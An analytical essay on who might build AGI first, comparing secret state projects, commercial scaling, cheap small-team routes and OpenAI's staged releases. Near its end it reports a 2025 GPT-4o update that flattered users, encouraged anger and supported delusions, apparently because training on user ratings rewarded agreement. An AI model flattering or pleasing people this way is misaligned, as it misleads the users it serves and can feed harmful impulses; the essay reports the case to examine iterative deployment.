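Gibbons raises a different objection to the nuclear comparison. In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and she accepts that AI raises a similar worry, because the heads of a few companies make decisions that could hurt millions of people. But an AI model, unlike a missile, may do its damage long after its release, when some of its many users misuse it. She cites two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to the public release of a general, improvable technology. A chain of command modelled on the one for nuclear weapons would define who in government may order an attack, but would cover little of what customers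 do with a product.

### Could a government take over?

In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Sam Altman wrote that once governments got serious about superhuman AI they were "likely to out-resource any private company". The Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes him and adds that the Manhattan Project, the space race and ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, show what the US government can do when it tries. Altman's claim is less obviously true now that the largest technology companies each spend more in a year than the whole Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation. A government that wanted its own project would have to outbid them for chips and staff, or use its legal powers against them.

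Taking over a company avoids most of the bidding, but it also makes the prediction harder to distinguish from one of commercial development. If a company signs a defence contract but keeps its staff and data centres and goes on selling weaker versions of its best model to the public, the government controls how the best model is used without having built it. Aschenbrenner would count some arrangements like this as "The Project", so he and his critics could easily both claim to be right in 2028. Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise the labs or put them on contract.

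By October 2026 the companies still employed the researchers and ran the data centres, although the US government had become more involved with their models. The merger Aschenbrenner expected had not taken place, and the core team had not moved to a secure location, but his forecast runs until the end of 2028.

### Would secrecy help?

Harris and Harris describe how an American lab close to superintelligence could still lose the race. Chinese intelligence steals what it needs from the lab, then sabotages the lab's work while Chinese companies finish building the system. Harris and Harris argue that a lab in this position has no lead until it improves its security, and that no company will do so alone because security work takes time. One former OpenAI researcher told them he guessed that the company's leaders knew this and didn't care, since falling behind would hurt them more than a mild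 government penalty.

The same report gives reasons to doubt that a state project would be much safer. American data centres rely on Chinese components, some of which could contain hidden means of surveillance or sabotage, and moving production home would take years. Much AI chip manufacturing takes place in Taiwan. The report also treats the many Chinese nationals in American labs as a security risk. Excluding them would reduce leaks, but the project would lose a large fraction of the country's best researchers.

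Hanson thought the wartime secrecy was an anomaly, and that governments' attempts to hold back encryption and supercomputers hadn't worked for long. Shulman and Armstrong answered that secrecy could be enough even if it eventually failed. Even with good spies, the Soviet Union didn't test a bomb until four years after the United States. That is a short monopoly for most technologies, but it would be a very long one if AI were redesigning itself every few weeks.

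A secret AGI project also has a disadvantage that the atomic project didn't have. A project that sells nothing has no revenue and doesn't learn from users as a company does, so it needs a government willing to pay for everything. Its rivals also have to guess what it is doing, and may conclude that it is close to winning. Harris and Harris want the American project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the start. A foreign government that read their report would have a good reason to do the same to the American one.

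### What the first Manhattan Project managed to hide

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or over $30 billion in today's money. About 125,000 people worked on it at its peak in 1944, many of them in construction, and far more worked on it over the course of the war. Spending in the peak year was about 0.4% of American GDP. The same share of today's roughly $30 trillion economy would be around $120 billion, more than the government spends on all its intelligence agencies together. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster would cost more than eight times that $120 billion.

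During the war, the Army could hide the money in large and vaguely worded military appropriations. In February 1944 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and a few senators learned of the project that June. Almost everyone else in Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was investigating waste in war spending, asked about a plant in Washington State, and Stimson persuaded him to stop. Truman got the full story only in April 1945, after he became president.

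Stalin knew earlier because Soviet spies had reported on British bomb research from 1941. The Soviets also had at least two sources inside Los Alamos besides Fuchs. When Truman hinted at a powerful new weapon at the Potsdam conference in July 1945, Stalin didn't seem surprised. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design.

Germany, the enemy that had prompted the work, never discovered how far the Americans had got. The project was only partly hidden from the press. In March 1944 a Cleveland newspaper published a story about a forbidden city in New Mexico that named J. Robert Oppenheimer as the man in charge but did not identify what he was making.

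As an analogy for AGI, the Manhattan Project supports the claim that a democracy can spend a noticeable part of its income on a weapon without public debate, at least during a world war. It gives much less support to the idea that a project can keep its methods from a capable rival. The starting positions also differ. In 1942 no company was selling small atomic bombs or had years of experience making them, so the government could start in the lead. A government that starts an AGI project now begins behind several companies, which would be its best source of methods and people.

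### The programmes governments announced

Governments publicly announced the ambitious AI research they funded in the 1980s. Japan presented its Fifth Generation project at an international conference in Tokyo in 1981 and began work the next year. Its engineers planned to build computers that would reason from stored knowledge and converse in ordinary language. The government spent some ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million, over about ten years.

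The researchers built machines with hundreds of processors that worked in parallel, and a programming language to run on them. Hardly anybody bought them. By then ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and researchers had lost some faith in programs that reasoned by logical rules. In 1992 the Japanese government offered the software to anyone for free.

Japan's announcement alarmed the Americans, which helped DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, win money for its Strategic Computing Initiative. DARPA published the plan in 1983 and spent about $1 billion over the following decade. It wanted an autonomous land vehicle, a computerised assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The vehicle drove itself along a test road in Colorado, initially at about walking pace. The programme also paid for important work on parallel computers, but it came nowhere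 near general machine intelligence.

These were the most prominent state attempts of their time to advance AI, and neither produced what its planners had described. They are fairly weak evidence about a state AGI project now, because their budgets were small by present standards, their computers were millions of times slower, and the methods of 1983 could not have succeeded on any budget. But they do count against the assumption that a government gets a breakthrough whenever it seriously tries.

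They also suggest why a state might prefer publicity. Both governments needed university researchers and private firms, and both wanted rivals and voters to see them leading. Harris and Harris describe infrastructure investments that China had announced, worth around a quarter of a trillion dollars after adjusting for price levels, as possibly the first move towards a national superintelligence strategy.

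### Could anyone hide such a project today?

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong could treat computing hardware as an ordinary product that inspectors would struggle to find. The hardware has since become harder to hide. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the leading AI chips, and only a few companies make the fast memory they need. An order for a hundred thousand chips would leave records with several of these companies. But companies buy millions of such chips a year, and a government could buy its chips through an ordinary cloud provider. Smugglers have also moved large numbers of restricted chips into China despite American export controls, so the records don't always show where the chips end up.

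A project's electricity use is harder to hide than its purchases. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, a hundred thousand chips would draw 150 megawatts day and night, about as much as 120,000 American homes. The site would need a substation and heavy power lines, as well as rows of cooling equipment on the roof or beside the building, because nearly all of that power turns into heat. Satellites can photograph all of this equipment, and infrared cameras can detect the heat. Lorries and construction workers would also be coming and going for months before any of it runs.

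A government can hide the purpose of a building that everyone can see. The NSA opened a data centre in Utah around 2014 that cost roughly $1.5 billion and could draw 65 megawatts. Journalists wrote about it during construction and later reported that electrical faults had destroyed equipment there, but they could not report what the computers were calculating. A state could also divide its chips among ten sites of 15 megawatts each. Each site would look like an ordinary commercial data centre, though the sites would need very fast connections to train one model together.

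People can also detect a secret project when researchers leave their jobs or stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Aschenbrenner's few hundred researchers would probably attract attention if they all left their jobs in one month. A stop in publication would be less informative now than in 1942, because the leading AI companies already keep many of their methods secret. The government could also avoid noticeable departures by secretly contracting a company whose researchers kept working at the same office.

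Secret nuclear sites provide the best record of how long such searches take. American officials say construction of Syria's hidden reactor began in 2001, but Israeli and American intelligence identified it only in 2007, a few months before Israel bombed it. The builders had put false walls and a roof around it. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, about two years after construction began. Iran began building its plant inside a mountain at Fordow around 2006, and Western leaders revealed it in 2009, although their intelligence services had known about it for some time.

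If intelligence services took two to six years to find a hidden data centre, a secret project might well finish training a large model first, even with many months of construction and research. A hundred thousand chips of the kind described earlier, working at 40% of full speed, would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in a hundred days. That is more than ten times what outsiders estimate OpenAI used to train GPT-4, though newer models have used more. A large data centre is probably easier to spot than a reactor because it needs much more power, but it is harder to recognise as part of a secret project because there are thousands of ordinary ones.

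There is no public evidence that any state has a secret AGI project ahead of the companies. This makes such a project less likely, but how much less depends on how easily the public would notice it. If someone initially gives a project probability p, and expects the public to notice an existing project with probability d, then after hearing nothing they should lower the project's probability to p(1 − d)/(1 − pd). Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that p is 10%. For a project with its own enormous data centre, d might be 90%, and the probability falls to about 1%. For a project that rents computing power from a cloud company under a classified contract and leaves its researchers where they are, d might be only 20%, and the probability falls only to about 8%.

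Public silence is also weak evidence about what governments know. Western intelligence services watched Iran's enrichment site at Fordow for some time before anyone announced it, and Stalin kept secret what the spy Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviets about the atomic bomb. An intelligence service that found a foreign AGI project might keep watching it or steal from it rather than reveal it.

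## Commercial scaling, and whether a cheap route remains

Companies openly run data centres with the hundred thousand chips that might give away a secret state project. They bought the chips largely because of a pattern that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). The researchers trained language models of many sizes and measured each one's loss, which is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. When they used more compute to train a bigger network on more text, the loss fell along a smooth curve, roughly as C^−0.05, where C is the training compute. Ten times the compute therefore cut the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute (2^20).

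Large increases in compute lowered loss only modestly, but those modest falls came with large gains in what the models could do. Loss also fell predictably as compute grew. OpenAI later forecast GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. Nobody could forecast as precisely which new skills the lower loss would bring, but a company seeking a hundred million dollars for a training run could now show investors a graph of the expected fall in loss.

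### Why the builder has to sell

On a curve like this, every improvement of the same size costs a multiple of the one before. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that compute for the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010. Costs grew more slowly because chips improved. Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch AI and his colleagues estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had risen 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or tenfold about every two years and eight months. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy estimates that the computing for GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Cottier estimates that the chips and energy for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained three years later, cost about $40 million.

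OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, of which it collected about $130 million. In 2019 it created a company that could take investors' money, because it expected to need billions for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July, and in June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.

Pilz and colleagues describe the years since then as a cycle in which investment, better models and more users reinforced one another. The largest AI machines of 2019 belonged to governments and were used for many kinds of scientific work, but companies built larger ones once they had products to sell.

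The argument is that performance improves predictably with scale, that each step up costs a multiple of the last, and that only customers and investors will pay for it. The last claim is the weakest. Google funded DeepMind's research for years, mostly from advertising revenue, while DeepMind sold almost nothing to outsiders. A government could also fund a developer that sells nothing. But each tenfold step leaves fewer funders who can afford the next one, and investors asked for tens of billions of dollars usually want to see some customers.

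### The bill so far

Pilz and colleagues collected public data on about 500 AI supercomputers. Their figures for the leading machine at various dates show how fast the price of being first has risen:

| Date | Leading AI supercomputer | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit (US government) | 28,000 | 13 MW | $200 million |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US government) | 38,000 | 40 MW | $600 million |
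| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a (Meta) | 25,000 | 40 MW | $900 million |
| March 2025 | Colossus (xAI) | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |

Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, and companies publish less about their machines than governments do, so the real shift may be larger. No government machine in the dataset cost more than $600 million.

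If the leading machine's power needs had kept doubling every year, it would have needed about 600 megawatts in June 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked xAI's Colossus 2 first, at about 946 megawatts. That figure is the capacity of a whole data centre, so it isn't quite comparable with one machine's needs, but construction doesn't seem to have fallen behind the trend. By Pilz and colleagues' conversion, 946 megawatts would supply nearly 800,000 households.

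Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026: *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). That is 77% more than in 2025 and roughly twenty times what the Manhattan Project cost in today's money. Not all of it is for training, since the companies also run finished models for customers and have businesses other than AI.

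Frontier developers' revenue has grown even faster, from a much lower base. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion a year later, according to Sherwood News (2026, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*). Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that it had more than tripled again (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*). A single source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*).

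Such figures usually take a recent month and multiply it by twelve, which makes a fast-growing company look better. Even if both are right, they add up to less than a fifth of what the four big spenders planned. The rest has to come from advertising, cloud computing, loans and investors who hope for growth. If customers stop buying more each year, the investors' money will probably be the first of these to shrink.

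### Who was trying before

In 2017 it wasn't obvious that money would determine who built AGI. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), the first survey of active AGI projects, found 45. Most belonged to universities or companies, and most were small. The large ones were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, a European Union programme to simulate the brain. Few had known military ties, mainly grants from American defence agencies to university groups.

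Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum found many projects that the earlier survey had missed (*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, 2020). In a programmers' forum thread titled *If the artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a dream*, QuantumRobin gives the 2020 survey's count as 72 and starts a list of examples with ACT-R, a computer model of human thinking from Carnegie Mellon University. The US Navy's research office has paid for much of ACT-R, but it is not a secret weapons programme.

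Both surveys relied on what projects had published, so a secret military project would not have appeared in them. They are good evidence that many small open projects existed, but they do little to rule out hidden ones. Fitzgerald and colleagues called their count a lower bound. They also noted that most of the corporate projects did not state profit as a goal, though it presumably was one for many of them.

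Counting projects also gives ACT-R and DeepMind equal weight, although DeepMind lost about £300 million in 2017 alone. Someone judging by the number of projects would have guessed that a university group with an unusual design was most likely to build AGI. University groups then fell behind as large models became more expensive. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that academic institutions' share of large machine-learning models fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

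### A brain for the price of a gaming computer

All of this assumes that AGI will come from scaled-up large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the nonprofit Astera Institute, thinks it won't. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he expects somebody to discover a different kind of AI that is far more powerful and needs very little computing. He took his subtitle from Yudkowsky's old phrase, "brain in a box in a basement". He also expects a sudden takeoff, but his case for it doesn't rely on the program improving itself, which was the part of the old picture that Yudkowsky had argued for hardest.

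Byrnes cites the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as evidence that such an AI is possible. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with six or so layers. Byrnes regards it as more or less one learning algorithm, which starts out random and has to learn everything. Like Yudkowsky, he points to the small genome and the recent split from chimpanzees, and he adds that humans invented farming, science and rockets with this one design, unmodified. Nobody knows how it works, so there is at least one very good learning algorithm left to discover.

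He had estimated the computing it would need two years earlier. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, took the brain to have 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, each passing on between 0.1 and 1 signals a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^14 signals a second. He allowed one arithmetical operation per signal and treated 10^14 operations a second as a generous upper limit, because a program need not imitate every detail of a neuron. (A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator that is multiplying them, which is far slower.)

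Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a computer with one gaming card of the time, Nvidia's RTX 4090, could run an AGI as inventive as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. The card performed 8.3 × 10^13 operations a second. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expected a human-level AI to need over 3,000 times that speed, even though the forecast was for passing a test that Byrnes considered much easier.

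By one estimate that Byrnes quotes, training one of today's LLMs takes several hundred million times as much compute as running it for the equivalent of one worker's year. For people the ratio is about 20, because raising an engineer takes about twenty years, compared with one year of engineering work. If brain-like AI resembles people in this respect, anyone with enough compute to run it would have nearly enough to train it. In 2025 Byrnes guessed that training brain-like AI would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for LLMs in 2022.

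His example of a 2022 model is GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 operations, so a thousandth of that is 2 × 10^22. One gaming card at the speed above would need more than seven years to do that many, so the gaming card is a bit of an exaggeration. Byrnes says he actually expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, the data-centre chips that xAI bought by the hundred thousand. Ten of them running at 40% of full speed would take about two months. At a rental price of $3 per chip-hour, the training run would cost around $42,000, which a well-paid professional could afford.

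Byrnes acknowledges that the estimate might fail, and worries most that researchers may miss some principle that saves the brain a great deal of work and make up for it with more computing. Jacob Cannell, who has also made his own estimate of the brain's computing power, told him that training would take about 1,000 such cards because of their limited memory. Byrnes had also guessed that an adult brain stores no more than 10 gigabytes of information. He raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books. That is more than the 24 gigabytes of memory on an RTX 4090, but Byrnes did not change his odds.

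Cheap training alone would only let many people use a method that was already known. For a small team to reach superintelligence first, Byrnes also needs it to take very little work to get there from a version nobody cares about. He estimates 0 to 30 person-years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario built on LLMs, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. LLMs imitate human text, so they become useful early, but Byrnes thinks they then struggle to get far past what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work everything out, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, so it would look useless for a long time. By the time it could handle language and do intellectual work that LLMs can't, it would have overcome every obstacle he can think of, and its owners could make it faster and larger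 and run more copies of it.

If Byrnes is right, the commercial cycle never starts, because the developers would have little reason to sell anything. They wouldn't need the money, and every engineer would be more useful improving the program. Byrnes thinks that once the method was known, probably tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to train a superintelligence. He expects the discovery in perhaps 5 to 25 years, but says that nobody really knows.

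### Would the first version be cheap?

An obvious objection is that someone would already have found an algorithm this valuable. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive as sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years before, but he offers counterexamples, including wheels on suitcases. He also points out that a million-dollar prize has not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, even though a proof could turn out to be short. The suitcase example is weak because no company was spending billions of dollars a year on suitcase research. The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison, but it also shows that the simplicity of a solution doesn't tell us when anyone will find it.

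Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made what seems to be the most damaging objection in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He argued that someone will have an inefficient version of the brain's algorithm before anyone has an efficient one. The inefficient version might need a thousand times as much computing as a brain, and the data centres that companies built for LLMs would be available to run it. He expects that, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

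Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with AlphaZero. He estimated that related systems needed roughly 30 to 300 times more compute to go from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play. Whether that gap is small depends on the developer's budget. Scaling up a $42,000 run by that much would bring its cost to between $1 million and $13 million, which an ordinary start-up might raise.

Another reader argued from evolution that the brain's algorithm was unlikely to do nothing until its last part was in place. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps immediately, the reader said, so if the algorithm has, say, twenty parts, each must have been useful when it appeared, and researchers who find half of them should already have something worth noticing. Someone replied that steam engines also developed through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but a piece-by-piece copy of a modern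 one may do nothing until the last piece is in. Byrnes replied that half the algorithm might well do something, but nothing that LLMs couldn't already do, so nobody would care.

Some readers doubted there was a great secret to find. One cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already found many of the cortex's tricks. This reader added that several rival network designs now match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, which suggests that design matters less than scale. Another thought relief would be the sensible reaction if LLMs stall, because neuroscientists have been looking for the brain's algorithm for a very long time.

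Byrnes's claim about running costs is his best supported. A brain uses about 20 watts, so human-level thinking can't inherently require a power station. But Byrnes's estimate, like Yudkowsky's for a desktop, doesn't cover a first attempt, which could easily be a thousand times less efficient. That attempt would need 10,000 H100s rather than ten for two months, at a rental cost of about $42 million. This is trivial for Google but far too much for a hobbyist. The most likely builder on this route may be a start-up that can show investors a promising small-scale result.

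Byrnes has not changed his mind much since. In early 2026 he admitted that LLMs could do more than he would have guessed, but he still thought they would never build new knowledge on top of new knowledge for years, as human scientists do. He expects LLMs to be useful tools in the search for the new kind of AI, like programming libraries. If they did more, such as discovering it by themselves, as some people expect, he thinks the result would be just as dangerous.

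Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, examined whether the history of LLMs supports Greenblatt's expectation of a long slog. He concluded that, once researchers had the transformer and knew how to size it properly, better learning algorithms improved training efficiency less than tenfold between 2018 and 2026. If researchers usually approach the best possible efficiency soon after a breakthrough, the next breakthrough could quickly become cheap. He called this fairly weak evidence and said he had no experience of training LLMs.

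### Yesterday's frontier at a discount

A small team may not need a new kind of AI if the existing kind keeps getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as reducing the training compute needed for a given level of capability through better algorithms or data. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a run that costs $1 billion today will cost $1 million after ln(1000)/ln(g) years.

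| Yearly efficiency gain | Years until $1 billion becomes $1 million | Growth in the leader's compute meanwhile, at 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 6.3 | about 7,000× |
| 6× | 3.9 | about 230× |
| 60× | 1.7 | about 11× |

The lowest rate is close to an older estimate from Epoch AI, in which the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every eight months. The highest comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI (formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute). Taking the median of the same data gives 16×. The analyst forecast 20× for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The wait would be 2.3 years at 20×, ten years at 2×, and sixteen months at 200×, so the claim that a small team will soon be able to afford this is very imprecise.

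The right-hand column of the table is why cheaper training doesn't by itself put a small team in front. The leading company can use the same efficient methods, and it has more money to use them with. A team that spends $1 million gets the system that cost $1 billion some years ago, and meanwhile the leader has trained something much larger. (Compute can't grow 4.1 times a year forever, and nobody should take the 7,000 as a forecast.)

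Small teams may not even get the full benefit of more efficient training. An influential estimate is that training efficiency improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find where this improvement came from. They removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's effect, and could account for less than a factor of 10. From other people's research, they estimated that the innovations they hadn't tested added less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

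Much of the rest depends on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, which reads text one piece at a time, grows with the size of the training run. Byrnes gives the example of a transformer that is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Measured the usual way, researchers would appear to have made a tenfold improvement over those seven years, even if nobody had any new ideas and companies just bought more chips.

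The researchers' own summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, attributes most of the decade's gains to innovations of this kind. A team with a small budget can download the design but can't afford to use it at the scale where it brings those gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that regulators probably won't achieve much by restricting algorithmic research if companies can keep adding compute.

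Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, shows that an individual can now afford to train a model comparable to GPT-2, one of the leading language models of 2019. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, using eight H100s for three hours. Karpathy puts the cost of training the original at $43,000, so the cost has fallen about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes tentatively attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to better engineering and 8 to better training data. At the same rate, a thousandfold reduction would take about seven and a half years.

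Data may well be the most important item on that list for a small team, because some of the best data come from other people's models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Byrnes thinks this is the main reason running a model of a given quality has become about three times cheaper each year. The cheap route therefore depends partly on the big companies, since small teams would have much less to copy if those companies had never trained their large models or didn't let others query them.

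A reader of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argued that Byrnes's modest account of algorithmic progress left out the most valuable methods. One is to train models by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, which the reader credited with advanced mathematics and useful programming agents. A smaller model trained this way can beat a larger one trained without it, which is an efficiency gain by Epoch AI's definition. This would help small teams catch up faster, but large companies can use the method too.

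Matching what the leaders could do a few years earlier would still be enough in some circumstances. One is that the leaders stop, because of a law, an accident, or a shortage of money or power. If the cost of reaching a given level falls sixfold each year, a team behind them needs less than four years to reach the same point for a thousandth of the price, and it can then carry on from there. Another is that scaling brings so little improvement that spending a thousand times as much buys only a slightly better system. And if a large company has already built an AGI, small teams will be able to build their own a few years later. They won't be first, but that hardly matters for some dangers, because a better AI elsewhere doesn't make a pandemic designed by an AI any milder.

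### Few people, lots of money

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and announced that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence. Three months later, Reuters reported that the company had raised $1 billion and had ten employees. It raised about $2 billion more in 2025.

The company resembles Yudkowsky's team in a basement, though nobody in 2011 imagined such a team having $100 million per employee. It also shows that a developer can put off selling anything for a while if investors trust its founders enough. Its $3 billion would have paid for less than half of Colossus, so if AGI turns out to require sheer scale, the company will need customers or investors who trust it much more. If AGI instead requires a new idea that works at a moderate scale, the company could pay for dozens of runs at the $42 million calculated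 above.

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer owned by a hedge fund, reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million. That figure covered only the rental value of some 2,000 chips for the run. It left out salaries, earlier experiments and the thousands of chips the fund had bought in previous years. To many people, the report seemed to prove that frontier models had become cheap. The run was a real achievement, but a newcomer with $5.6 million and no experience could not have done the same.

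AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make headcount even less informative. Ten people who each direct a hundred agents have a workforce of a thousand that outsiders wouldn't notice. If an agent costs $5 an hour to run, the team would spend about $44 million a year on computing instead of salaries to keep a thousand working around the clock, not counting experiments. The team probably rents the agents from a frontier developer, which can run more of them, may have better ones that it doesn't sell, and can close the team's account.

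Agents would help a small team most if Byrnes is right about how little work remains. A thousand agents, each as good as a researcher, could do thirty person-years of work in eleven days if they could divide it up, but researchers seldom manage that. Training compute would then cost less than the agents. But a team that built AGI this way would still owe its success to the companies that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs and then rented them out.

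## Public release in stages, and use inside the company before it

A small team that rents AI agents can use only the models that their developer has released. OpenAI has argued for years for iterative deployment, in which developers release their models early and in small steps. If companies did this all the way to AGI, millions of people would already have used something nearly as good, and AGI would surprise hardly anyone. But a company always has a model for a while before its customers do, and during that time the project is quite like a secret one.

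### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

OpenAI first released a model in stages in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, which could write a few coherent paragraphs, but published only a small version because it was worried about misuse. It released a medium version in May and a large one in August, when it said that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already out, could still change its plan for the full model. The full model, more than twelve times the size of the first, followed in November. OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the time between releases allowed it to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

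Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version before it 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

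The delay gave OpenAI time to study GPT-2, but other developers had released larger models by November. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes several attempts to reproduce GPT-2, some of them successful. Leaks can also disrupt a developer's release schedule. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, but someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

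When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights on its own servers and sold access, so it could now see what customers were doing and cut them off. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often in ways it hadn't expected. It had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but found people advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers because it expected propagandists to want long articles. A trial showed that the limits made little difference, and OpenAI came to think that short posts might be the greater danger.

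ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) called it the latest step in iterative deployment and invited users to report problems, with up to $500 in credits for the winners of a feedback contest.

### The argument for releasing early

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Sam Altman published in February 2023, is the fullest early statement of the policy. He argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and governments time to understand the technology, adapt the economy and pass laws. OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems first would minimise situations in which humanity has only one chance to get something right. Altman added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted.

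Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* linked the policy to a change in how the company expected AGI to arrive. OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine a single moment when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, the only way to practise for AGI was to treat current systems as more dangerous than they looked, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and thought the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

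Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account of GPT-2. He replied that nobody had based the caution on a belief in sudden AGI, and that the release was entirely consistent with iterative deployment (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). The four versions and the partners' research support his view. He worried that the company's account would put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to delay a release, and that the company would "just keep shipping" unless there was overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

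OpenAI's argument depends on four assumptions: a model's faults show up when people use it, the early faults are small enough that everybody survives them, the developer corrects them before it builds something much stronger, and society adapts in the meantime.

### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it was supporting delusions. OpenAI began to restore an earlier version on 28 April.

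OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its test results before releasing an update had looked good and that the few users who tried the update had liked it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. It later promised to add such tests and to let more people try updates before release.

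This example supports OpenAI's case for releasing models in stages. The company's tests missed a fault, the public found it within days, and OpenAI could fix it by going back to the old model. But the update had also trained GPT-4o on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had probably contributed to the flattery, because people tend to reward agreement. User feedback, which is supposed to reveal faults, had therefore probably helped to cause this one. If the flattery had been subtler, more users might have enjoyed it and fewer would have complained.

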